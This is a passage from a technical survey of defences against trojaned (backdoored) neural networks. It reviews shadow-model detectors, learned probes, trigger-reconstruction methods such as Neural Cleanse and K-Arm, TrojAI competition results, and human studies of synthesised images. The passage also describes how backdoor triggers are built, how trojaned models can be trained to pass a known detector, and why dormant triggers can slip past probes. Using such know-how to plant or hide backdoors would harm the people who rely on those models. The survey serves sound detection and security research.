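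x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

where m is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the pattern and α is its transparency. If α is 0 and m covers a few pixels, the trigger works like a sticker. If m covers the whole image and α is 0.9, it is a faint overlay, which changes a pixel of brightness 0.2 to 0.28 where the pattern is white. The target class and the share of poisoned images are also random.

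For each of five tasks, they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models. They then tested the detector on 256 clean models and 256 trojaned models for each type of attack. The AUC averaged 0.97:

| Task | Small patch | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Electricity records | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | – |

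In the film reviews, the trigger was a word or two. Words cannot be changed in small steps, so Xu and colleagues optimised the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent words, and fed these directly to the suspect model. This requires access to the layer that turns words into numbers, so the method is no longer fully black-box for text.

Both parts of the training were necessary. Replacing the trained probes with random ones lowered the AUC by as much as 30%. A version that learned only from clean shadow models scored 0.62 for patches on digits and did no better than guessing on some other tasks.

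The detector also found trojans that the formula cannot produce. It scored at least 0.98 on all-to-all attacks and on models whose weights the attacker had changed directly. On five larger trigger shapes absent from training, the AUC was at least 0.97 for digits and at least 0.89 for CIFAR-10.

To see how the detector handled unfamiliar architectures, Xu and colleagues trained it on cat-and-dog classifiers with five architectures and tested it on classifiers with a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Each AUC was calculated from only 32 test models, so the exact values are uncertain.

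An attacker who knows both the detector and its fixed set of probes can train a model to pass. In tests by Xu and colleagues, such models always passed. Their countermeasure is to give the detector random weights, freeze them, and train only the probes. The defender can repeat this for each batch of suspect models without retraining the shadow models. The AUC averaged 0.89 against an attacker who knew the procedure but not the random weights, compared with 0.96 when nobody was trying to evade detection.

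### A result that others could not reproduce

Hussein and colleagues ran the released code for litmus patterns on the public CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet collections, using the number of patterns that had worked best in the original experiments. Over ten sets of patterns for each collection, the AUC averaged 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the 1.00 and 0.94 that Kolouri and colleagues had reported. Random noise had scored about 0.64 on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments.

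Hussein and colleagues do not explain the gap. Chance is unlikely to account for it on CIFAR-10, where the published score is six standard deviations above the average of their ten runs. The sets of models also differed slightly. Kolouri and colleagues describe 800 CIFAR-10 models for training and 200 for testing, while the public collection has 1,000 and 200, but the extra training models should have improved the score.

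Overfitting seems more plausible to me. Ten CIFAR-10 patterns contain 30,720 adjustable numbers, and the search fits them to only 1,000 models, so it could easily find patterns that separate those models and no others. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, found signs of this in other tasks. Their directly optimised probes looked like adversarial noise. When they used random synthetic inputs instead and trained only the predictor, the results were about as good or better.

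Xu and colleagues' probes are a counterexample, since they clearly improved detection despite being just as free to overfit. But Xu and colleagues used four times as many shadow models and a wider range of triggers. Nobody seems to have tested whether litmus patterns would do better under the same conditions. For now, the published litmus-pattern scores are weak evidence, and the case for trained probes depends more on Xu and colleagues' results.

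### Probes that predict accuracy and training data

Kahana and colleagues dealt with the overfitting by restricting what the search can produce. In their method, ProbeGen, each probe is xⱼ = G(zⱼ), where zⱼ is a short list of numbers specific to that probe and G is a generator shared by all the probes. The search adjusts both G and the zⱼ. G is a stack of linear layers with no non-linear functions between them. Such a stack can compute only what a single linear layer can, but training it tends to produce simpler solutions. For images the layers are convolutional, which gives the probes some local structure.

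They tested this on two kinds of prediction. In one, each model is a small network that stores a single picture by returning the brightness at any position, and the task is to identify what the picture shows. In the other, the models are CIFAR-10 classifiers and the task is to predict their accuracy without any test images. The measure for accuracy prediction is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

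Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, then extended the signature to include the activations of every hidden layer. Their method, HiddenProbe, did slightly better again:

| Task | Directly optimised probes | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit a network stores (accuracy) | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Which item of clothing it stores (accuracy) | 0.808 | 0.877 | 0.886 |
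| Classifier accuracy, first collection (τ) | 0.936 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| Classifier accuracy, varied architectures (τ) | 0.889 | 0.932 | 0.940 |

HiddenProbe's advantage was larger for classifiers of photographed house numbers, where τ rose from 0.873 to 0.957. HiddenProbe also predicted the accuracy of small transformers, with a τ of about 0.92 for both digit and news classifiers. However, it reads hidden layers, which requires more than black-box access.

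Part of what ProbeGen picks up is simply that accurate classifiers gave sharper probabilities on the probes than poor ones did. A predictor given only the spread of each set of probabilities still reached a τ of 0.877.

Related work applies the probes to one layer's weights without running the model. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) gives the basic formula S = XU, where X is the layer's weight table, U is a set of learned vectors and S is the response passed to the predictor. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such probes to predict which classes a model's fine-tuning data contained. The models in each group shared a pre-trained ancestor. Subtracting the ancestor's weights before probing raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% for ResNets but made no difference for one of the four architectures. Learning what to subtract, instead of always using the ancestor, gave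 the best results on all four, between 79.1% and 97.3%.

None of these newer methods has been tried on trojans in the experiments described here, so it is an open question whether a shared generator would rescue litmus patterns. (Owners also use chosen inputs to prove that a model is theirs, but those probes have to single out one model and its copies.)

### What a few probes can miss

Sarangi and colleagues also proved that, for a network with smooth activation functions and q weights, 2q + 1 randomly chosen probes are almost always enough to determine its function completely. The digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used has 281,034 weights, so a smooth version of it would need about 562,000 probes for this guarantee. Reading the hidden layers of a fully connected network reduces the number to slightly more than the width of its widest layer, except for some exceptional settings of the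 weights.

For ReLU networks, no finite number of output probes is enough. The reason is easy to see with a single input:

h(x) = 100·(ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6))

This function rises to 10 at x = 0.5 and is zero outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. If no probe falls inside that interval, the network gives the same responses as one that always returns zero. A dormant trigger is a bump of this kind, and however many probes the defender uses, there is always a gap between them where one would fit.

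Sarangi and colleagues have a weaker guarantee for ReLU networks. If two networks agree on enough inputs drawn at random from some distribution, they are probably close on average over that distribution. This guarantee is little help with a trigger that almost never occurs in that distribution.

Detecting a trojan is easier than determining the whole function, because the detector only needs trojaned models as a group to respond differently from clean ones. Ten probes can be enough if trojan training also changes how a model responds to inputs far from the exact trigger, as the results of Xu and colleagues suggest it often does. But a negative result on ten probes cannot rule out a trigger that has no such effect.

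### When the training pays off

Almost all the computation happens before the defender checks the first suspect model. For digits, Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to train each of their 4,096 shadow models and another 125 seconds to train the probes and detector, a total of roughly 14 hours on one graphics card. After that, each suspect model took 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needs no such preparation but took 57 seconds per model, so the trained probes take less total time after about 860 models. Xu and colleagues also got good results with only 256 shadow models, which would lower that number to fewer than 60.

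TRIGS also needs shadow models, so it requires no less preparation than litmus patterns. It then takes 4,000 optimisation steps to test each suspect CIFAR-10 model and 400,000 for each suspect ImageNet model, while testing a model with ten litmus patterns takes ten forward passes.

As with TRIGS, the defender has to repeat the preparation for every new task, because a probe's responses are comparable only if the outputs mean the same thing in every model. Kahana and colleagues note that the joint search is also demanding for large models, because it has to pass gradients through several whole models at once, which takes about as much computing power as training one. On Hussein and colleagues' ImageNet transformers, the litmus-pattern search required too much computation and did not converge. Probes would save the most computation per model on networks of this size, but so far only the slower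 method has worked on them.

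## Reconstructing the trigger in image classifiers

A detector trained on shadow models gives a score but doesn't show what the trigger looks like. Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that works as a trigger, which the defender can paste onto ordinary images to see whether the model's predictions change. In its basic form, the search needs only the suspect model and some clean images.

### One pattern for many images

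Activation maximisation can find an image with a high "dog" logit in almost any classifier, clean or trojaned. A trigger must make the classifier label nearly every image "dog" while changing only a small part of each, which is harder. A trigger search therefore optimises a single change across many clean images and penalises its size.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe the change with a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern has a colour for each. Pasting the pattern onto an image x gives

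x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a suspected target class t, they look for the mask and pattern that minimise

Σ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The sum runs over the clean images, ℓ is the usual classification loss with t as the label, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the images to class t with as small a mask as possible. The defender doesn't know the target class, so they repeat the search for every class.

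The three-class example from the discussion of TRIGS shows how the trigger search differs from activation maximisation. Its logits were A = x₁ − 2x₄, B = x₂ − 2x₄ and T = x₃ + 4x₄, with the trigger on the fourth pixel. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the clean images are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). A white pattern with a mask of m on the fourth pixel raises T to at least 4m and lowers the correct logit of the first two images to 1 − 2m. A mask slightly above one sixth therefore sends all three images to T. Sending them all to A or all to B takes a mask of about one whole pixel, as would sending them all to T without the trigger weights. Activation maximisation drew T's ordinary pixel (x₃) as well as the trigger, but the trigger search leaves the ordinary pixel out because changing it uses more of the mask for the same effect.

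### The outlier test

Wang and colleagues then compare the sizes of the masks. If the classifier has a real trigger, one class should have a much smaller mask than the rest.

Suppose the searches for a ten-class model end with masks of 15, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84 pixels. The median is 71. The distances from the median are 56, 11, 7, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13, and their median is 6. Multiplying this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution, gives 8.9. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 8.9, so the 15-pixel mask has an index of 56/8.9, or 6.3. The test flags every class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

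An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the 15-pixel mask inflates it. Here it would be 18.4, which would put that mask only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

The test only compares masks with one another. If the smallest mask in the example had 50 pixels instead of 15, its index would be 2.4 and the test would still flag it, although it would not be much smaller than the others.

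### What Neural Cleanse recovered

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned models and their clean counterparts. The smallest mask had an index above 3 in every trojaned model and below 2 in every clean one. The recovered masks were all smaller than the planted triggers (sizes in pixels):

| Model | Classes | Planted trigger | Recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
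| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The first four models had learned from poisoned training data to respond to a white square in the corner of the image. The search found a pattern in the same place, sometimes with a few pixels missing or the wrong colours. In the last two models, the attackers had designed the triggers to activate particular neurons. The patterns recovered from these models looked different from the planted triggers and appeared elsewhere in the image.

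All six recovered patterns still worked on more than 97.5% of images. They also strongly excited the same neurons near the output as the planted triggers did. A reconstructed trigger can therefore set off the hidden behaviour without resembling the one the attacker planted.

Six models with one target class each are a small test, and Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing on Huang and colleagues' larger collections.

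### Starting from inside the network

Neural Cleanse works back from the output, whereas ABS (artificial brain stimulation) starts with a hidden neuron. ABS runs clean images through the network, replaces one neuron's activation with a series of higher values, leaves the rest of the layer unchanged, and records the logits. A neuron is suspect if raising its activation makes the network predict the same class whatever the image shows. ABS then looks for an input pattern that activates the suspect neuron. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), this second step is the Neural Cleanse search with an extra loss term that rewards high activations in the suspect neurons.

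Stimulating a neuron can reveal a dormant trigger that input gradients miss. In the earlier example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 10·ReLU(x₄ − 0.5), setting the ReLU's output to 0.5 raises the score by 5, which exposes the neuron. As in activation maximisation, an input that activates the neuron is easier to find if the search uses the neuron's value before its ReLU, although in a deep network other inactive ReLUs may still block the gradient to the pixels. Stimulating neurons one at a time can miss a trojan whose effect is spread over many of them.

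*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Ren Wang et al., 2020) describes a detector that needs no clean images. It starts from random noise and searches for a mask and pattern that maximise the activity of neurons in the second-to-last layer. It also adjusts how much each neuron counts, so that the search can concentrate on the ones that respond most. If the logit of one class rises by more than a set threshold between the start and end of the search, the detector reports a trojan with that class as the target.

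This works if trojan training produces neurons that an input can excite unusually strongly, much as Chan and Ong assumed of their "poison" neurons. The search doesn't have to go through the classes one by one, but the threshold has to be chosen for each network because the scale of logits varies between networks.

According to Reese and colleagues, methods that start from neurons are more precise than those that work only on the input, but they require a lot of computation in a large model because there are many neurons to examine.

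### A margin instead of a pattern

MM-BD gives up the mask and looks only at how far one logit can rise above the others. For each class c, it computes

max over x of [f_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(x)]

with pixel values kept in their normal range. Since a trigger raises the target's logit and lowers the others, the margin grows from both sides. In the three-class example, the largest possible margin is 1 for A, 1 for B and 7 for T, where the logits are 5 for T and −2 for the other two. Without the trigger weights it would be 1 for all three. MM-BD fits a distribution to the margins of the other classes and calculates how unlikely the largest margin would be if it came from the same distribution.

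This test needs no clean images or shadow models, and it doesn't limit the area a trigger can cover. However, it returns only a number, so it doesn't give the defender a trigger to try out. It also depends on clean classes having similar margins, which may not hold for every type of network. In Hussein and colleagues' tests, it did well on convolutional models and poorly on vision transformers.

### Spending less effort on unpromising classes

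Searching class by class is slow when there are many classes. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for the YouTube model, or 5.2 hours for all classes, and a full search of the more complex face models could take 17 days. The target class was already near the top of the ranking after about ten iterations, so they stopped early and finished the search only for the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones, which they added to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This took 1.3 hours and gave an anomaly index of 3.92, almost the same as the 3.91 from the full search.

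K-Arm makes this choice repeatedly during the search. Its name refers to the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide a budget among slot machines with unknown payouts. K-Arm works on one class at a time and favours classes whose masks are already small or shrinking quickly. It chooses partly at random, so a class that starts badly can still get another turn.

Reese and colleagues give two examples of why this matters. In one trojaned model, the target class had the smallest mask after the first round of optimisation. In another, the target class's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round, so a program that discarded classes after one round would have missed it. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS and was slightly more accurate, though it did no better than guessing on Hussein and colleagues' vision transformers.

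### Natural triggers

A trigger search can also succeed on a model that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier trained on aerial photographs of many schools with football pitches but few military bases with them. It learns to treat a pitch as evidence of a school. Building a pitch on a base could then make the classifier label the base as a school. The pitch is a natural trigger, because it works like a planted one but comes from an ordinary flaw in the training data.

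Nobody has directly measured how many clean models have natural triggers. Test staff in the programme that Reese and colleagues describe looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. These made up between 1% and 14% of the clean models in the rounds on image classifiers, and 11% in one round on object detectors. They may have natural triggers, or the detectors may have misclassified them for other reasons.

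The staff then searched for natural triggers in traffic-sign classifiers by optimising patches of several sizes. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels in the corner of a 256 by 256 image fooled nearly every model, probably because the classifier treated the patch as the main sign. Smaller patches on the sign itself, covering 5% to 15% of it like the planted triggers, were much less reliable. The staff reported that none of these worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Optimised patches were more effective than black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs of the same size, so merely covering part of the sign wasn't enough.

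In the trojaned models, some of these searches found the planted trigger by accident. When the image's original class had a planted trigger, 73% of the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time sent the image to the attacker's target class, and most of them looked similar to the attacker's pattern.

The staff concluded that natural triggers had not distorted the programme's scores. But to avoid this kind of confusion, they had trained the test models to resist adversarial examples and had rejected inaccurate ones. A model from a public repository may not have been trained or screened in either way. The Purdue University team found that natural triggers caused many false alarms in the August 2020 round, and attributed this to a lack of adversarial training.

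Adversarial training may not fully solve the problem, however. In the February 2021 round, the clean models that detectors most often got wrong tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the others. The staff did not establish why.

In object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in an image, natural and planted triggers are harder to separate by success rate. Clean detectors often have natural triggers that work more than half of the time. A detector with a planted trigger may respond only to the exact pattern, so the search might recover an approximation that works 50% to 70% of the time.

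The Purdue team's Ex-Ray filter examines how a recovered trigger works inside the network. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, make the network label each class as the other. It then finds the neurons through which the trigger changes the network's label. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is supplying normal features of the target class, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17–41%.

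### What an outlier test can prove

If the outlier test flags a class, the defender knows that a small pattern sends almost every clean image to that class, and that the search found no comparably small pattern for most other classes. The defender can confirm on fresh images that this weakness is real, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. In the trojaned YouTube model, the test flagged 23 classes besides the real target. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem in practice, because these classes are unusually easy to attack and the user should know about them. That is a fair answer if the user wants to repair the model, but it doesn't help them decide whether to accuse the supplier.

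The anomaly index indicates how rare a mask size would be in a clean model, not how likely the model is to be trojaned. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 0.3% of classes in a clean model would have an index above 3, counting masks both larger and smaller than the median. Wang and colleagues nevertheless read an index above 3 as a 99.7% probability of infection.

False alarms are also more likely in a model with more classes. If the mask sizes of clean classes were normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would flag about 2.3% of them. That would be 29 of 1,283 classes, and a clean ten-class model would have a one in five chance of at least one false alarm if its mask sizes varied independently. Yet the clean YouTube model had no flagged classes. Its mask sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution, so the threshold is better seen as a value that happened to separate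 these models than as one with a known error rate.

If the test flags nothing, the defender learns even less. The search may have failed to find the trigger, or too many classes may be targets for any to stand out. Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are not targets. If five of the ten classes in the earlier example were targets with 15-pixel masks, and the other five had 75-pixel masks, every class would have an index of 0.67 and the model would pass.

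### The TrojAI tests

The most extensive tests of trigger reconstruction took place in TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reese and colleagues describe it in their final report. In each round, NIST released a set of labelled models for research teams to develop detectors on, and withheld two more sets for testing. The teams submitted their programs, and NIST ran them on machines without internet access so that nobody could inspect the test models and work out the answers by hand.

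The image classifiers classified traffic signs, which the staff had pasted onto photographs of streets and other backgrounds. The triggers were coloured polygons on the sign or in the background, or photo filters that changed the whole image. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. A model could have up to four triggers.

The table shows the AUC of trigger reconstruction in the vision rounds, for the teams from Purdue, the research institute SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington:

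| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classifiers, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

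Purdue's scores are surprisingly steady, given that each round was meant to be harder than the last. But Reese and colleagues present these as the rounds in which trigger reconstruction performed acceptably, so it may have failed in the missing rounds.

Some methods add further steps to the search and outlier test. TopoTrigger, from the SRI team, generates several different candidate triggers and favours those made of few connected pieces. It then passes their shape, colour and effect on the labels to a detector trained on labelled models. The detector's accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in training models, so this version of trigger reconstruction does benefit from shadow models.

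At first, NIST ranked the teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of being trojaned gives a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a 90% probability. Some teams put effort into rounding or capping the probabilities, which improved their ranking without separating clean from trojaned models any better. NIST later made AUC the main measure.

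### Overfitting and sensitivity to settings

A team could submit an entry roughly every 12 hours, so it might have tuned its detector to the test set by trial and error. The staff checked for this by comparing scores on the two withheld sets, since tuning would help only on the set the teams had been submitting to. In the February 2021 round, the scores on both were similar. However, many entries did better on the public training models than on the withheld ones. Three early entries from Purdue's team did very well on the public models but poorly on the withheld ones. The team's next entry did worse on the public models and much better on the withheld ones.

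Detectors often failed to transfer even from one round of image classifiers to another. The staff tested detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from all three. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. Purdue's team improved over time, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and fairly well on the December ones. The staff wanted to try older detectors on the September 2022 models too, but the detectors could not load those models after an upgrade to the software library.

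The staff also examined which properties of a suspect model made detectors fail. They included every detector that had performed well enough, whether it reconstructed triggers or analysed weights. In September 2022, accuracy was 87% on models with more than 15 classes and 76% on models with fewer. It dropped by more than 20% on trojaned models without a photo-filter trigger. On the object-detection models of August 2022, accuracy was 94% for those NIST had trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% for those trained longer. A model's architecture usually made little difference.

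These patterns are hard to turn into advice. In February 2021 the less accurate models were harder to judge, but in September 2022 the more accurate ones were. Many of the settings also varied together, so the staff could not always tell which one was responsible.

### Moving to other kinds of model

Reese and colleagues found that a technique for one kind of AI often fails on another, and that adapting it took the teams considerable work. Object detectors, for example, take images as input just as image classifiers do, but a search for the trigger has to consider which object it affects, which class that object should become, and which of the many possible boxes to change. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours per model, while the rules allowed ten minutes.

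Purdue's solution, ODSCAN, first selects a few likely pairs of original and target class. It then optimises a trigger on all the boxes for a few steps and continues with only those where the target class is gaining most. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, which suits triggers that someone could attach to a physical object but excludes patterns scattered over the image and filters over the whole scene. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per model and averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

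Input gradients also worked well on one of the non-vision tasks. The SRI team examined software agents that had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into lava. For each agent, it computed the Jacobian of the outputs on ordinary game states, then trained a detector on these Jacobians. In one example, a clean agent's gradients showed that lava made it less likely to move in that direction, while a trojaned agent's gradients showed no such effect. The detector had an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 on a randomised version of the game without retuning. It could detect trojaned agents without the trigger because the trojan had changed their gradients even on ordinary game states.

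In the cybersecurity rounds, SRI's methods scored 0.99 on models for Android apps but only 0.71 on models for network traffic. (The programme's language-model rounds called for a different kind of search.)

### Comparison with weight analysis

For three of the vision rounds, Reese and colleagues give results for both trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. The best AUCs they list are:

| Round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
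|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The models' origin probably explains much of this, since weight analysis works best when the models share a pre-trained ancestor. The August 2022 models also had only two architectures and one dataset. The February 2023 models were more varied, which makes a trojan's effect on the weights harder to distinguish from ordinary differences between them. Trigger reconstruction is less sensitive to this variation because it tests what the model does with an image.

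Weight analysis is usually much faster. In most of the rounds it entered, one team's method processed all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. But in the February 2023 round it had to extract so many features that it took 34 hours, and it still did worse than trigger reconstruction.

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, particularly in the later rounds with larger models. They also propose screening models with weight analysis and then reconstructing the trigger to confirm any suspicion. Detectors with different weaknesses seem to complement one another. In the two rounds where the staff tested this, one on images and one on text, combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining those of any one team.

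### Large, varying and multiple triggers

Most trigger searches assume that the trigger is small and always looks the same. A photo filter changes every pixel, so the mask for the target class may be as large as the masks for other classes. In TrojAI, the teams typically used trigger reconstruction only for polygon triggers and detected filters with other methods. A trigger that slightly warps the image is even harder to describe with a mask and a pattern, because the colours it produces depend on the original image. *BEAGLE* shows that a search may work for one type of trigger and fail for another, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know which type to expect.

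*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to earlier methods not allowing for the many ways of constructing a trigger. It searches for a mask, a pattern and a transformation of the image at the same time. For example, the transformation can turn pixels into waves of different frequencies, and a trigger that covers the whole image may take up only a small region of those frequencies. Across nine architectures and eight types of attack, the reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of images. The search can therefore find working triggers of many kinds in trojaned models, but this result doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise. A wider search is also more likely to find a natural trigger in a clean model.

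Reese and colleagues report that triggers can be harder to find when several lead to the same target class, because the most effective pattern may be a mixture of them. An attacker can also require two triggers together, one in an image and one in a question about it. For models that answer such questions, the SRI team searched for both triggers jointly, using the features that the model extracts from the image rather than the image's pixels. This raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

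A trigger that works only on images of one class makes the search much longer, because the defender has to try pairs of classes. A model with 43 classes has 1,806 such pairs. The YouTube model has about 1.6 million, and at 14.6 seconds each an exhaustive search would take nine months on one graphics card. Shortcuts such as K-Arm's reduce this time by selecting likely classes early, so they are most likely to miss triggers that emerge slowly.

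## What people can find by looking at synthesised images

A detector can process the pattern from trigger reconstruction or the picture from activation maximisation as numbers, but a person who wants to know what triggers the hidden behaviour has to recognise what the image shows. Several groups have measured how well people do this.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict what excites a channel in GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that suppressed it. The participant had to pick which of two photographs, one from each extreme, excited the channel, so guessing would be right half the time.

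Ten people familiar with image networks took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time when the reference images were made with Olah and colleagues' method, and 92% when the references were photographs. With photographs they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more certain. Without references, they did little better than guessing. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to help more than the synthesised images.

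A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 laypeople, gave the same ranking, and the experts did no better than the laypeople. When participants saw only one image that strongly excited the channel, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 64% with a synthesised image. In the first experiment, channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

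Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable for ordinary use, but a defender's photographs are unlikely to contain the trigger, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind of image is better for finding a trigger.

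### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of synthesised images also argue that these images isolate the cause of a unit's response. A photograph of a dog shows eyes and a face together, whereas a synthesised image might show only the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim by covering different parts of a photograph with a square. Participants saw two copies of the photograph, each with the square in a different place, and had to choose the one that excited the unit more.

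The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five groups:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | about 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside the important part | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthesised images helped, but no more than the alternatives. Many units respond to the main object in a photograph, which explains why people scored 60% even without reference images. Always choosing the copy that leaves this object more visible gave 63%. Inattention does not explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

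*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 174 participants and three networks. People chose correctly more often with MACO's images than with those of Olah and colleagues.

### More networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images for every network, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training did make that network's synthesised images considerably more useful, as one might expect from its clearer gradients.

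The usual version of the test is also very easy, because the two photographs come from opposite ends of the unit's range of activation. For two networks, the researchers chose less extreme photographs, with the exciting one at around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised images and also dropped sharply with photographs. People had learned to recognise the images that activate the unit most strongly, but not much about how it responds to other images.

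Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that even the scores on the easy version are partly misleading. They replaced the strongly exciting references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what excites it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the suppressing images to rule out the wrong answer without knowing what the unit responded to. But elimination alone can't explain why participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did better with photographs than with synthesised images, because they also did better with photographs when they saw no suppressing images.

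Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. In one, people clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active, so the results don't show how much the synthesised image contributed. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score ranged from 71 to 86 across six vision transformers.

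People's confidence was a poor indicator of how well they understood a feature. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but on those features their clicks were the least accurate and their descriptions agreed least with one another. A defender could also feel sure about what a picture shows and be wrong.

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to name images without giving them a list of answers. They scored each name by how close its meaning was to the correct class. The median score for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the older methods, on a scale where identical meanings score about 1. But the images showed ordinary classes, for which VITAL has real photographs to work from.

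### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested people on triggers directly. They fine-tuned a 1,000-class ResNet-50 on poisoned data to plant 12 triggers of three kinds, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 points. They could check every answer because they knew what they had planted.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often they worked |
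|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present in the image | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any image, and the others worked only on images of one class. For example, the green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but was not meant to affect images of other classes.

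The researchers ran nine synthesis tools on the network:

- Four versions of activation maximisation, which differed in how they represented the image and in whether they targeted the class's logit or ten neurons that contribute to it.
- TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse.
- Adversarial patches, which optimise a square of pixels to cause the target label wherever it appears.
- Two versions of "robust feature-level adversaries", which optimise a patch through an image generator so that it looks more like a real object.
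- SNAFUE, which searches about 265,000 natural image patches for those that affect the network in the same way as a synthesised patch.

For each trigger, a participant saw ten images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and another group saw the images from all nine tools together.

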